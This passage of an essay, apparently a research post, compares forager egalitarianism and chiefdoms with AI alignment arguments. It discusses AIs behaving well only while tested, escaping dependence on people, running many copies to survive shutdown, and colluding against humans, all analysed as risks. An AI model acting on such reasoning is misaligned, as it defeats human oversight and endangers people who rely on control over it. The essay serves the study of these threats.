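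Singh and Glowacki think persistent dominance-seeking fits a past that mixed egalitarian and hierarchical societies. If people who tried to dominate a camp had almost always met ridicule, exile or death, the tendency's survival would be puzzling. It is easier to explain if many of our ancestors lived where a person could accumulate resources and use them to coerce others. Selection would then have favoured people who sought dominance where it benefited them and held back where it was dangerous. Singh and Glowacki find similar flexibility in war, since many peoples never fight wars and others quickly gave up fighting when conditions changed.

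The behaviour doesn't show which history is right, since Boehm can also explain it as a legacy of ape-like ancestors. Under both explanations, people today still have a desire to dominate that other people help to restrain, and this matters more for the arguments about AI than which history is right.

A simple model shows how seldom domination has to be safe for selection to favour opportunists. Compare people who never try to dominate anyone with opportunists who do so whenever they think nobody can stop them. Let *q* be the share of chances that really are safe, *b* the reproductive gain from taking a safe one, *m* the probability of mistaking a dangerous chance for a safe one, and *k* the reproductive cost of that mistake. Opportunists leave more descendants if

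$$qb > (1-q)mk$$

Suppose a mistake loses ten times what a success gains. Opportunists who misjudge one dangerous chance in 50 gain overall only if more than 17 per cent of all chances are safe. If they misjudge only one in 500, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that opportunists need fewer safe chances to gain overall if they are better at telling when others can stop them.

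Hendrycks uses Boehm's observation that aggressive people usually behave well because they expect punishment, so they survive and pass on their inclinations. An AI might be very good at telling when it is being tested, and it could likewise behave well until the test was over. Good behaviour while people can still shut an AI down is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not.

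The same conditions can produce different motives in different kinds of minds. Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes much of human morality to an innate part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward. If he is right, an agent without anything like it could live among equals and learn only that cooperation sometimes benefits it, and when. A long period of equality might have strengthened such a drive in humans, but AIs do not inherit it.

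AIs get their dispositions from training, which can reward helpfulness directly, without a society of equals. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that writing code to give a brain-like AI good social motives is an unsolved problem. He also advises against using a blind, evolution-like search to produce nice AIs in a setting where cooperation benefits them, which is one way developers might try to apply the hopeful argument.

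### The arguments under three histories

If nearly everyone lived in egalitarian bands until farming began, that history fits the warning's first premise well, at least for relations between men. It also best supports the hopeful argument, because selection would have had the longest time to turn cooperation among equals into a lasting motive. If Boehm is right that levelling helped altruism spread, altruism would have spread furthest under this history.

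But hierarchy returned within a few thousand years of the first farms. If tens of thousands of years of equality had made everyone value equal treatment for its own sake, would-be chiefs should have been rare, even where land and stored food gave them an advantage. Hierarchy could have returned even if most people had become gentler and more generous, because a few ambitious men with loyal followers are enough to found a chiefdom. Similarly, a thousand cooperative AIs would not make humans safe if one domineering AI became stronger than all of them.

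If Pleistocene societies were diverse, the warning's first premise is false as a general statement, because some of our ancestors became kind, or stayed kind, under chiefs. That could be good news, since it would mean human kindness never depended on everyone being equally strong. The evidence from recent foragers with chiefs is less encouraging, because how well people were treated depended a great deal on what those people could do about mistreatment. Northwest Coast nobles courted commoners, who could move to another household, but they could kill slaves, who had nowhere to go.

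But some people treated the powerless as their own. John Gyles's master among the Maliseet gave up corn and blankets to save him from torture, and many North American peoples took captives into their families, though an adopted captive was also a useful worker. A diverse past therefore weakens the claim that kindness evolved only among equals, although the treatment of slaves suggests that it is less reliable between unequals. A diverse past also weakens the hopeful argument, because selection would have favoured people who noticed who had power and adjusted their behaviour. AIs trained in many different situations might learn to do the same.

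Seasonal alternation between equality and hierarchy would make present conditions even more important. Genes do not change between summer and winter, so people who obeyed a command in one season and ignored it in the next must have been responding to circumstances. The warning's second premise would then matter more than its first, since the same people would have lived under both arrangements.

One hopeful feature of this history is that people who held power gave it up every year. The Kwakiutl dancers who acted as police lost their authority when the ceremony ended. But they went back to living among people who expected them to stop, and the Plains police lived among armed men who could have resisted them. Even so, southern Cheyenne police sometimes coerced people in their winter camps, after the tribe had dispersed. A comparable arrangement for AI would give it authority for a particular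 task while people kept the means to take that authority back. This would not show what an AI would do if people lost those means.

The warning holds up better than the hopeful argument under all three histories. Its second premise is about how people behave when nobody can stop them, which researchers can study in living people without knowing how Pleistocene societies were organised. Its conclusion can also rest on Soares's argument that different minds could solve the same social problems in different ways. The hopeful argument requires parity to create a motive that persists after parity ends. A history of near-universal equality would be the best evidence for this, but even after such a history, many people seem to have remained willing to dominate others when they got the chance.

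### A chief and an AI that needs no followers

Even the most powerful chief differs from the AI in the warning, because a chief's power depends largely on other people. The Calusa king needed commoners to feed his household, soldiers to collect tribute and nobles to carry out his orders, and any of them could have betrayed him. He had to sleep and eat, and one well-placed attacker could have killed him. He was far more powerful than any single fisherman but weaker than his subjects combined.

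In the bargaining model used earlier, a slave who produces 100 units of food and has no hope of escape loses about 70 to the owner. The owner leaves the other 30 only because he wants the slave alive and working next year.

If a machine could do the same work for 20, replacing the slave would leave the owner with 80 instead of 70, and in the model he would have no reason to keep feeding the slave. An AI that could run its own power stations, factories and repairs would be in this position towards everyone, whereas slave owners, the closest parallel among foragers, still needed the people they mistreated.

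AI systems still depend on people, who make their chips, supply their electricity and can switch them off. While that lasts, a powerful AI, or the company that controls it, is somewhat like a chief who must keep his followers. It might also gain human followers by offering them money or protection, and use them against everyone else. The history of chiefs is more useful for this period than for a later one when AI no longer needs people. But needing followers limited a chief only if they could leave or fight back, so the important question for AI is whether people keep practical control over what it needs to run.

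An AI might also be much harder to kill than a king. A Hadza man can protect himself from a stronger neighbour with a single poisoned arrow. An AI could run as many copies in different places, so destroying one might achieve little. Hendrycks accepts that weapons helped even out differences in strength between people, but doubts that any would be as effective against a robust AI.

Hendrycks suggests that many AIs with different goals, helped by humans, could band together to restrain any one of them that tried to seize power. This applies Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy to machines. Hendrycks wants developers to build the means for such cooperation early, and says the approach can work only while no single AI is stronger than all the rest combined.

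How likely that is depends on how unevenly power is spread. Suppose there are ten AIs, and the second has half as much power as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The strongest then has 34 per cent of the total, and the others can outmatch it if they stay united. But if the second joins it, the two together have 51 per cent. Now suppose power falls off faster, so that the second AI has a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The strongest then has 65 per cent of the total, and no coalition of the others can match it.

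Even if the AIs remained evenly matched, the balance of power among them might not include humans. Hendrycks warns that AIs able to cooperate could also collude against people, and he suggests trying to prevent this by making them depend on humans in some way. But he expects competition to weaken that dependence, since AIs that did not need humans would be more efficient.

A balance of power can leave some people out, as it did among foragers. Even among the peoples Woodburn called the most equal, it protected men much better than women. On the Northwest Coast, rivalry between nobles benefited commoners but led to more raids for slaves. AIs might restrain one another just as effectively and still have no reason to restrain themselves towards humans, unless humans had something to bargain with or the AIs cared about them anyway.
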